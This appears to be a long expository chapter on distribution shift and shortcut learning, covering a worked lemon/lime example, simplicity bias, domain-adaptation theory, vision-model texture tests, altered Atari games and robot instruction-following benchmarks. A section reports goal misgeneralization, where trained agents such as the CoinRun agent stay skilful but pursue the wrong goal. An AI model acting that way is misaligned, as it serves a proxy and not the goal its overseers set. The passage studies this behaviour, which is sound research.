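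No rule is robust to every concept shift. If the plant's owner swapped the names "lemon" and "lime", a previously perfect sorter would mislabel every fruit, even though neither the fruit nor the camera had changed.

### A worked example

Suppose a plant receives two equally common kinds of fruit, lemons (y = +1) and limes (y = −1), and measures a shape x₁ and a colour x₂ for each:

x₁ = y + n₁, where the noise n₁ has standard deviation 1

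x₂ = y + n₂, where the noise n₂ has standard deviation 0.5

Both noise terms are normally distributed (bell-shaped) and independent of each other and of y. A lemon has a value of about 1 on each feature and a lime about −1, but colour is the more precise feature.

To find the best rule, compare how probable a pair of readings is for a lemon and for a lime. The logarithm of the ratio has one part for each feature:

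shape: [(x₁ + 1)² − (x₁ − 1)²] / (2 × 1²) = 2x₁

colour: [(x₂ + 1)² − (x₂ − 1)²] / (2 × 0.5²) = 8x₂

The fruit is more likely to be a lemon when 2x₁ + 8x₂ is above zero or, dividing by 2, when x₁ + 4x₂ is above zero. The best weights are 1 for shape and 4 for colour, because the noise in colour has a quarter of the variance of the noise in shape.

For a lemon, the score x₁ + 4x₂ has a mean of 1 + 4 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. The rule is right when the score is above zero. This happens with probability Φ(5/√5) = Φ(2.24), or 98.7 per cent, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. By symmetry, the rule is equally accurate for limes. A rule using shape alone would be right Φ(1) = 84.1 per cent of the time.

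The table shows what happens if the plant keeps this rule while the colour readings change. The last column gives the accuracy of the best rule for the new conditions.

| Colour after the change | Learned rule | Shape alone | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98.7% | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| Fixed at zero | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Noise only (x₂ = n₂) | 67.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Shuffled among the fruit | 53.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
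| Raised by 1 for every fruit | 83.6% | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| Reversed (x₂ = −y + n₂) | 9.0% | 84.1% | 98.7% |

With colour fixed at zero, the score is x₁, so the learned rule does as well as shape alone. This is a covariate shift. For a fruit with a colour reading of zero, the probability of being a lemon depends only on shape, and it is the same as before the change. The rule misclassifies more fruit because the task is harder, and no other rule would do better. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that covariate shift can still harm a rule that was not the best possible to begin with.

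The other changes alter P(Y | X), so the rule itself becomes wrong. If colour is pure noise, the rule still multiplies it by four. A lemon's score then averages 1, with a standard deviation of √5, so the rule is right Φ(1/√5) = 67.3 per cent of the time. Shuffling the colours is worse, because half of the fruit then have the other kind's colour. It is also hard to notice, because each colour reading is as common as before. When the lamps raise every colour reading by 1, nearly all the mistakes are limes classified as lemons. If colour is reversed, it outweighs shape. A lemon's score then averages 1 − 4 = −3, so the rule is right Φ(−3/√5) = 9.0 per cent of the time.

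A label shift leaves the accuracy at 98.7 per cent, but most of the fruit in the lemon bin can still be limes. If only one fruit in a hundred is a lemon, misread limes make up about 56 per cent of the bin.

More data from the original conditions doesn't prevent this failure. The learner estimates the weights 1 and 4 more accurately, so its accuracy after a reversal settles at 9.0 per cent. A learner that had stopped early with equal weights would score 96.3 per cent in the original conditions and 50 per cent after a reversal. Testing on more fruit from the same supplier doesn't reveal the problem either, because relying on colour is right in those conditions, where the learned rule scores 98.7 per cent and beats shape alone by more than 14 points.

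### When two features always go together

In the worked example, the data determine the best weights. They could not if every yellow fruit were also pointed and every green one round, because several rules would then fit equally well, as they did for Harnad's machine that sorted trees from animals. Adding more training or test fruit from the same supply would not distinguish between those rules.

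Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found it in systems for vision, medical imaging, language and genomics. The same training procedure could produce many models that performed equally well on held-out data but very differently in use. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes between two such rules in robots that take spoken or written instructions. If training always paired instruction A with visual cue A and instruction B with visual cue B, the test pairs instruction A with cue B and records which task the robot attempts.

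When the training data fit more than one rule, something in the learner determines which one it adopts. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) with pictures made of two halves. In one class, a handwritten 0 appeared with a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 appeared with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit. Scrambling the digits reduced performance to chance, while scrambling the vehicles left it perfect. Larger networks and several standard remedies gave the same result. This preference for the easier feature is called simplicity bias. It can be influenced, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found networks that do use the vehicles in the same task.

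A learner can even prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the category in training) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, the main feature was right 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's values were 64 times as large. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible rule would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear networks had little of this bias, but a single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network favoured whichever shape covered more pixels, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. This may be why networks so readily use backgrounds as cues.

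*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for images that differ mainly in texture. Networks relied on a few coarse patterns even though the many fine patterns were more predictive. They could learn the fine patterns once the coarse ones were removed from the training images.

### Why the easy feature wins

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed mathematically how one feature can displace another during training. Each example in their model is a string of +1s and −1s. The category depends on whether the first two values differ, which neither value reveals on its own. The third value is a shortcut that matches the category in all but a small fraction λ of examples.

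Their proof covers a small network trained the usual way, by many small corrections. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies nearly every example correctly and with confidence, so little error is left to correct, and the weights for the real rule hardly grow. If λ is small enough, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut works and zero on the rest. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn the real rule if there were no shortcut. The researchers also have preliminary evidence that when λ stays fixed, the network eventually learns the real rule but keeps the shortcut as well.

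Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a more general account. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length for a rule p is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits the rule costs per example because its predictions are imperfect. A complex rule replaces a simple one when N exceeds the difference in L divided by the difference in D. Suppose a colour rule takes 200 bits and a shape rule 2,000, and the colour rule wastes an extra 0.1 bits per fruit. The learner should switch to shape after 1,800 / 0.1 = 18,000 fruit. If colour and shape always go together, the colour rule wastes nothing extra, and the learner never switches.

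Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The amount of data at which real networks switched features closely followed the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. When the watermarks predicted the answer better than the digits' shapes did, networks trained on moderate amounts of data used the shapes, while networks trained on a lot of data memorised the watermarks and used those instead. More data therefore helps networks avoid a shortcut that sometimes fails in training, but it can also let them learn a more elaborate one.

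The size of the benefit from imperfect correlation is clear in a test by Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They gave each of the ten digits its own texture and trained simple classifiers on top of fixed image representations. When texture always matched the digit in training, the classifiers were right 98.7 per cent of the time on matching pictures and 0.5 per cent when texture and digit conflicted. When texture matched in only three quarters of the training pictures, the second figure rose to 38.3 per cent. The price was a fall to 91.2 per cent on matching pictures. (Tests on larger systems come later.)

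Simplicity bias also helps a network by keeping it from memorising its examples. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace the bias to the ReLU, a common component that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. They searched for better replacements on a range of tasks. Some tasks benefited from a bias towards more complex functions, but for image classification the best replacements were almost identical to what engineers already use. They measured only ordinary accuracy, though, so the result doesn't show that the bias is harmless after feature statistics change.

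### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a learned rule in new conditions. They call the learning conditions the source, S, and the new conditions the target, T. For every rule h in the set H of rules that the learner could adopt, with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(U_S, U_T) + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

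The left side is the rule's error in the target, and ε_S(h) is its error in the source.

The quantity d measures how different the source and target conditions are for this learner. Two rules in H may disagree about objects more often in one set of conditions than in the other, and d is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of rules in H. The learner can estimate d from unlabelled samples U_S and U_T.

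The square root allows for the chance that those samples are unrepresentative. It shrinks as the number m of objects in each sample grows, and it is larger for more flexible sets of rules, whose flexibility v measures. (The paper calls this number d, the VC dimension.)

The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in H can achieve. If λ is large, no rule in H works well in both conditions, so learning from the source alone can't be expected to succeed.

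The reversed-colour case shows how the terms add up for linear rules when the samples are so large that the square root is negligible. The source error is 0.013. The divergence is 0.652, the gap between how often the rules "lemon if x₁ is positive" and "lemon if x₂ is positive" disagree before the reversal (17.4 per cent of fruit) and after it (82.6 per cent). No other pair of linear rules has a larger gap. To find λ, we pool the fruit from both conditions. Colour indicates the right kind in one half of the pool and the wrong kind in the other, so it carries no information overall, and the best single rule, linear or not, uses shape alone. That rule errs on 15.9 per cent of the fruit in each condition, so λ = 0.317. The limit is therefore 0.013 + 0.652 + 0.317 = 0.982, and the learned rule's actual error is 0.910.

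The limit is close to the real error in this case but useless in others. With colour fixed at zero, two rules with colour thresholds just above and just below zero disagree about every new fruit and almost none of the old ones. The divergence term is then 1, and the limit exceeds 100 per cent, although the real error is 15.9 per cent. The divergence can therefore be large even when the learned rule is already perfectly suited to the new conditions. A small divergence doesn't guarantee a low error either. If the owner swaps the names of the fruit, the divergence is zero, because the fruit are the same, but λ is 1. Measuring λ requires labels from the new conditions, which the learner usually lacks.

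### Looking for features that stay the same

A learner with data from several environments can look for features that are stable across them. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this comparison into a method for finding causes. The method tests, for each set of features S, whether P(Y | X_S) is the same in every environment, and reports as causes only the features that appear in every set that passes. The reasoning is that if S is the set of direct causes of Y, and nothing interferes with Y itself, then changes elsewhere do not alter P(Y | X_S).

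The fruit before and after the reversal can be treated as two environments. The probability of a lemon given its shape is the same in both, so shape passes, but colour fails, both alone and combined with shape. A learner that uses only shape is 84.1 per cent accurate in both environments. The empty set also passes, because half of the fruit are lemons in each environment, so no feature is in every set that passes. This is the right result for a method designed to find causes, since being pointed doesn't make a fruit a lemon. A learner designed to make robust predictions must instead use the most accurate set that passes.

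The method can rule out colour only if colour goes with kind differently in each environment. Peters and colleagues point out that identical environments can leave every set of features as a candidate. They also assume, for the most part, that no hidden factor influences both the features and the category, and that the category's own mechanism stays fixed. This last condition can easily fail. If lemons become rare, the probability that a lemon-shaped fruit is a lemon falls, even though the shape of lemons hasn't changed. A feature can also be the same everywhere without being useful. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) mentions background patterns and traces of image processing that persist across all the available data but contribute little or nothing to the prediction.

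Pixels are not ready-made features like shape and colour, so later researchers tried to learn the stable features along with the rule. In invariant risk minimisation, the best-known attempt, a network is trained to find an internal representation on which the same classifier is best in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski analysed this method in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), using a model whose smallest case is the fruit example. When the features mix linearly, the method finds the stable ones if there are more environments than unstable features, and otherwise it relies on unstable ones. Two environments are enough for one misleading colour, but a photograph might have thousands of unstable features. For nonlinear mixing, they constructed a predictor that looks almost ideal in training but has almost zero accuracy when the unstable correlations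 reverse. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that a practical version of the method can fail even when the environments contain enough information to identify the stable feature.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models that used all the available features with models that used only the causes of the outcome. They tested 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. In every task, the models that used all the features were more accurate in both the old and new conditions.

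Two replies appeared in 2025. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. They found that the relation to the outcome had changed most for many supposed causes and hardly at all for many other features. In their simulation, the causal feature did better once the other features' relation to the outcome was reversed. Reddy and colleagues attribute the gaps to hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome and that differ between environments. For example, American states set their own rules for food stamps, so a model that keeps only what holds in every state discards useful information about each state. Their 2026 conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, report 80.9 per cent accuracy in new environments for a plain neural network and 65.5 per cent for invariant risk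 minimisation. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) similarly concludes that when some causes are unobserved, using only the observed ones can be worse than using everything.

The fruit example suggests that both sides can be right. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy by 14.6 points as long as colour keeps the same relationship to category. If colour is reversed for only some of the fruit, the learned rule remains more accurate than shape alone until the reversed share reaches about 16 per cent. The shifts in the 16 tasks may have been too mild, or may have affected the wrong features, for a more cautious rule to do better. Even so, the causal approach has shown little benefit on real data of this kind, and a learner seldom knows in advance how severe the next shift will be.

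A few labelled examples from the new conditions can help the learner decide which features to use. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must choose among several candidate sets of stable features. For linear prediction of a quantity, it proves that the number of labelled examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the gap in error between the candidates, and that no method can choose reliably with too few examples. Sorting fruit follows the same pattern, though the exact rates differ. After a full reversal, the learned rule gets about one fruit in ten right and shape alone gets eight in ten, so ten labelled fruit would almost always be enough to show that shape is better. If only a fifth of the fruit are reversed, shape leads by about three percentage points, and several hundred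 labelled fruit would be needed.

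## Tests on trained vision models, game-playing agents and robots

A trained vision network has millions of weights, too many to read directly like the two in the fruit example. To find out which cues the network uses, researchers usually change one feature of the input, keep everything else as constant as they can, and measure how much worse the network performs. The same method works for robots and for agents that play video games, although a low score can have more causes in those systems.

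### Shape and texture in vision models

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested 12 networks and 20 people in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories, such as knives and ovens, from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and made copies that each lacked one kind of information. They damaged shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the object's outline but leaves many of its parts whole, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. They damaged texture by smoothing away fine detail with a filter that keeps edges sharp, and removed colour by turning the picture grey. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the 16 names.

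The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

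The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same design and number of weights, so the large difference in their results comes from training. The modern version trained longer and on more heavily altered pictures. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people. The plain ViT is just as large as CLIP but did clearly worse on the 6 by 6 shuffle, so size doesn't explain CLIP's result.

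*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters all over an image. A program repainted one picture in the texture of another, so that a cat, for example, kept its outline but had an elephant's skin. ResNet-50's top answer for that picture was "Indian elephant". The test used 1,280 of these cue-conflict images, made from objects and textures that all four networks in the study named correctly when each was shown alone. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, ResNet-50 22.1 per cent and VGG-16 17.2 per cent.

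Geirhos and colleagues thought networks relied on texture because of the pictures they were trained on. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right ImageNet category among its top five predictions 70 per cent of the time, so a network could do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. They repainted every training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time. It was also more robust to every kind of image distortion they tried except blurring.

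Burgert and colleagues have several objections to the cue-conflict test. The repainting covers the background as well as the object, so each picture contains far more of the texture than of the shape. (Hermann and colleagues' networks likewise favoured whichever coloured shape covered more pixels.) The textures also contain small pieces of shape. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. The test also shows only which cue a network follows when two disagree, and the network may need the other cue on ordinary pictures.

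Part of the dispute is about the word "texture". Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, although each bottle has a shape, so they would also count some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape as texture. In Burgert and colleagues' figures, smoothing the texture reduces the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with basic training slightly more than the 3 by 3 shuffle does. But the same network loses 72 per cent of its accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle, which leaves the texture inside each piece intact. A network that merely tallied textures should hardly be affected by that shuffle, so the texture account is too simple even for ResNet-50, the network that made it famous.

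The newer figures have weaknesses too. Shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet. Some modern training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which may have prepared the networks trained with them for the test. The largest network in the study has 88 million weights, so we can't use the results to compare the much larger vision-language models of late 2026 with people.

The cue a model relies on also depends on its task, as it did for Fitzpatrick's circle-catching agents. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of images, it relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial photographs.

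### Recoloured, rearranged and simplified games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In video games, the reward is usually the score, and the agent often sees only pixels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. The researchers altered the games with a toolkit first described in *HackAtari* (2024), which overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs.

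Most of the alterations were meant to make the game easier, or at least no harder. If an agent scores lower on an easier game, the difficulty of the task can't explain the drop. The table shows typical scores before and after a change for agents trained with three standard methods.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player's figure turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
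| Breakout: all blocks turned red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Pong: opponent stops moving as the ball leaves it | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: all dangers removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

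The two Breakout rows show that the DQN and PPO agents perform much worse when the ball and paddle change colour, but hardly any worse when the blocks do.

In Pong, the cue was the opponent's paddle, which people would hardly think of using. The paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents use it to work out where the ball is. When the opponent freezes, its paddle stops following the ball, and an agent that used to win by 18 points loses by 15, even though the opponent isn't defending properly. Maps of the pixels that influence the agent would not have revealed this reliance on the opponent's paddle, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

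Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people, each of whom practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The agents' scores fell sharply under most of the same changes. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based methods, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

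This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. People played the altered version last, after more practice. Scores were also measured as the change from a player's own earlier score, and a beginner has more room to improve than an agent near its ceiling. But neither point explains why changing the colour of an agent's figure would make it stop scoring in Boxing.

### Losing the skill or pursuing the wrong thing

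A low score doesn't show why an agent failed. In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to reach her joey, but she also earns points by punching monkeys and collecting fruit. Blüml and colleagues think their agents had learned to put fighting ahead of the rescue. If so, an agent that scores nothing once the monkeys are removed may still be able to climb and punch, but no longer has the monkeys it was responding to.

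In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it remains skilful but pursues the wrong goal. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which a figure runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

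An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the number of coins it collects can look respectable. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, the main agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could come entirely from the main agent getting stuck or killed less often.

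Langosco and colleagues also examined two parts of the agent, one that chooses actions and another, called the critic, that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the final wall passable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic had learned to value the wall, the part that chooses actions had learned to go right, and neither had learned to use the coin.

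To make the distinction precise, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path. On one, it is heading for some goal, and on the other, it is a device following an arbitrary rule from situation to action. If the two explanations start out equally likely,

P(goal-directed | path) = p_goal / (p_goal + p_device)

where p_goal is the probability of the path averaged over possible goals, and p_device is its probability averaged over possible rules. They calculated this for a small grid maze. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old location came out as goal-directed with a probability above 99.9 per cent. A memorised path that got stuck after the starting point moved came out at about 7 per cent. The calculation is impractical for large games, and it classifies behaviour, so a high value doesn't mean that the agent represents a goal. "Go right" could be as simple a program as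 the one in Alexander's blue-minimising robot.

Sometimes it isn't clear which object is the wrong one. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the result shows that the agent favoured colour, but not that it made a mistake.

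A little more variety in training can repair the CoinRun failure. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. Other failures need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also used a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear in a growing region around that corner, the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

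### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and put it in the basket", and produces movements for a robot arm. Researchers usually test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. The best models succeed well over 95 per cent of the time, but the objects in the tests are in almost the same positions as in the demonstrations.

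Even models from 2026 do much worse when conditions change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot policies (systems that turn observations into movements) under 22 changes made before a task and 20 made during it. On unchanged tasks, the policies' success rates ranged from 63.8 to 98.5 per cent. Average success rates fell to 33.9 to 71.2 per cent with changes made beforehand, and to 35.3 to 81.8 per cent with changes made during the task.

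Two sets of tests from 2025 show in more detail what the policies depend on. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 altered tasks covering seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for a policy called π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, before and after extra training on more than 20,000 varied runs.

| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
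| Camera position | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Image noise | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All changes | 53.6% | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Some of the high figures are less impressive than they look. Changes in lighting do little harm partly because many of these robots have a second camera on the wrist, close to the objects. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of the time. OpenVLA-OFT coped with reworded instructions largely by ignoring them, and on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always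 involved the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. The policies they examined tended to go for the soup anyway, so a robot like this can handle soup without connecting the word "soup" to it.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that robot policies relied heavily on where objects were placed. Asked to pick up the salad dressing, the robot reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. It picked up a tin of soup if one was there instead, and closed its gripper even if nothing was there. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was replaced with "xxx". Success rates above 90 per cent on the original LIBERO benchmark often fell to zero when objects changed places or the task changed.

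### What better training has fixed by late 2026

*ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, the highest total in recent papers. Its policy is a world action model, which predicts how a scene will change as well as choosing movements. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the two most damaging changes were an unfamiliar starting pose for the robot and a moved camera. The *ΔWAM* policy scores 96.2 per cent with unfamiliar starting poses, but it still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements. *ObjDream* (2026) reports 84.4 per cent overall and more than 98 per cent for changes in lighting and in background. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 82.5 per cent overall, but only 70.2 per cent when the camera moves.

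These totals can hide very different weaknesses. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) leads comparable systems when the camera moves but scores only 53.5 per cent under new lighting and 55.6 per cent with new backgrounds. *X-World* (2026) reports a total almost seven points above OpenVLA-OFT's, but its policy does worse on three of the seven kinds of change, including image noise, where it trails by 16 points.

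Systems built to handle changes in camera position now do so much better. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), unfamiliar camera positions in simulation reduced the performance of π0.5, the successor to π0, by 16 percentage points and that of the new policy by less than one. Results on real robots are similar. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system that redraws the live image as it would look from the original camera position. With the camera moved, it succeeded 85 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for π0.5. In *AnyViewDex* (2026), a robot hand had to lift eight unfamiliar objects seen from six angles. It succeeded in 1.4 per cent of trials after training with a fixed camera and in 30.2 per cent after training with varied camera positions. Most of the improvement came from adding two training signals, which encouraged the network to represent different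 views alike and to keep track of positions in three dimensions, and raised the success rate to 76.7 per cent.

Moved objects and changed tasks remain much harder for robot policies than reworded instructions or camera changes. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) succeeds on 93 per cent of LIBERO-PRO's reworded instructions but only 18 per cent of tasks with moved objects and 21 per cent of those with new goals. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports the same pattern for a policy that scores 94.5 per cent on LIBERO-Plus's camera changes. π0.5 scores about 86 per cent on LIBERO-Plus in the *ΔWAM* comparison, but only 11 per cent on LIBERO-PRO's position swaps and redirected instructions in *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026). That paper's own policy, which builds on video prediction, scores 45 per cent.

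The best result among these policies comes from a small one. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) moved and rotated every object in LIBERO's demonstrations at random, carried tasks into other rooms and reworded every instruction. Its policy also receives an explicit list of the objects in view and their positions. The policy averages 55 per cent on moved objects and changed tasks, where the best of six earlier policies averaged 11 per cent. Over the whole of LIBERO-PRO, it averages 72 per cent, against 53 per cent for π0.5. It has 0.21 billion weights, while π0.5 is built around a 3-billion-weight model. Tripling the size of the part that produces movements raised the overall score by only one point.

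Singh and Kanjilal work for the company that developed the policy, and they trained each version only once. Part of RageVLA's lead over π0.5 also depends on scoring. On changed tasks, π0.5 scored 1 per cent in earlier results but scores 26 per cent when given the same instructions as RageVLA, which scores 52 per cent. Singh and Kanjilal also mention a different approach, in which a large language model writes and debugs a program for each task. Its reported success rates are high on both moved objects and changed tasks.

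Training on varied data mostly helps with the kinds of variation it includes. RageVLA never trained on recoloured objects, and its lowest score on LIBERO-PRO is on a group of tasks where the objects look different. OpenVLA-OFT is an even clearer example. Extra training on LIBERO-Plus data raised its score on that benchmark by almost 12 points, but on the changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* it averages 59.2 per cent with this training and 59.3 per cent without it. The improvement did not carry over even though the newer benchmark contains some similar changes, including to the camera.

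### A bad category or a bad controller

An image classifier only has to name what is in a photograph. If its score drops, either its category has failed or the picture has become harder, and people's scores on the same picture help to distinguish these. A robot has to recognise the soup, choose it, reach it and grip it, and its success rate depends on all of these steps. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* warns that even when a robot reaches for an object's old location, this doesn't show that it has memorised its movements.

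Some failures clearly involve more than recognition. OpenVLA-OFT's performance drops most when its arm starts in a new pose, even though the soup is the same and in the same place (the wrist camera's view does change). A change in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* to how the robot executes its movements takes the same policy from 97.1 per cent to zero, and the robot's category of soup is probably not the cause. The robot that grasps at air is more like the CoinRun agent. It can reach and grip, but a place on the table controls these movements when the bottle should.

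Singh and Kanjilal could test the two parts of their system separately because one part passes a list of objects to the other. When they shuffled the positions on the list but left the camera images unchanged, the success rate fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent, so wrong positions alone are enough to make a good policy fail. With the correct list, the policy still succeeded in 86.5 per cent of attempts after the target had moved 28 centimetres.

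Accurate perception isn't enough for success, though. In new layouts created by the researchers, the system found 99.5 per cent of the objects, with a typical error of less than 3 millimetres. Yet on two of LIBERO-PRO's four groups of tasks, it succeeded only about half the time once objects had moved. The paper doesn't measure how well the system perceives those scenes, but if it perceives them equally well, most of the remaining failures must arise when the policy chooses an object or moves the arm.

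The Atari results suggest the same division. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the types and positions of the game's objects directly, rather than having to find them in the pixels. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, but most still lost a large part of their score when the gameplay changed, since an agent given the exact positions of both paddles can still follow the wrong one.

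Newer robot tests are designed to find the step that fails. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) pairs each altered run of a household task with an unaltered run of the same task, so researchers can see where the two diverge. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) argues for scoring a robot's ability to handle unfamiliar objects separately from its ability to move correctly under disturbance. Separate scores would distinguish a robot that can't tell that a new kind of tin is a tin from one that can't grip it.

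## Tests on animals, children and people who gained sight late

Researchers can test animals much as they test robots, by changing one feature at a time. Sometimes people have already changed a feature by accident, by leaving something in an animal's surroundings that resembles what it is looking for.

### Beetles on bottles and mayflies on roads

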